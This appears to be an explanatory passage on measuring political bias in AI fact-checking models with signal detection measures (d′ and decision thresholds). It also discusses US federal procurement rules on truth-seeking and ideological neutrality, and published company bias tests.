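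No choice of thresholds gives B the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate on both sides, unless it accepts everything or rejects everything. Since d′ is z(H) − z(FA), two sides with the same H and FA must have the same d′, and B's d′ differs between the sides. The developer could equalise both rates by making B worse on the left, but this would help nobody. Reversing a random 17.5% of B's verdicts on left-leaning claims would lower its hit rate there to 76% and raise its false-alarm rate to 24%.

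The best standard depends on what the model is for. If a platform hides posts that the model rejects, people whose true posts are hidden have the strongest complaint, which favours equal hit rates. If the model selects claims to repeat in a news summary, spreading falsehoods may be the greater harm, which favours equal false-alarm rates.

Better evidence makes the choice matter less. With the equally informative documents from the earlier example, B could hold false alarms at about 2% on both sides and still accept 98% of true left-leaning claims and 91% of true right-leaning ones, which would narrow the difference in hit rates from 35 points to 7. It therefore makes sense to reduce a sensitivity gap before setting the thresholds. Model A doesn't face this choice because its d′ is the same for both sides, so equal thresholds would give both sides the same hit rate and the same false-alarm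 rate.

### Federal rules and company tests

US federal rules on political bias in models refer to both accuracy and neutrality, but set no numerical standard for either. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the White House budget office's memo on how agencies should apply them. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for both principles on 20 October 2026 and told them compliance is mandatory.

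The truth-seeking principle requires truthful answers to factual questions, which mainly concerns d′. It also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which concerns when to answer "unsure". But a model can be equally accurate on both sides and still have a threshold gap, as Model A does.

The neutrality principle is more relevant to the threshold gap. It bars models from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas" and developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments. However, measuring a gap can't establish intent, and a gap that a model learned from its training text might not break the rule on developers.

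Vought's memo requires vendors to supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, which compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI had published a test the month before that grades answers to neutral and slanted questions for faults such as one-sided coverage. Both tests concern differences in how a model treats the two sides, which is closer to c than to d′. Neither measures c, however, because neither calculates hit and false-alarm rates from claims known to be true or false.

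Prompt pairs that test factual claims need an answer key, because a model should treat the two claims differently when one is true and its mirror image is false. A model that always gave both claims the same verdict would look perfectly even-handed but have a d′ of 0.
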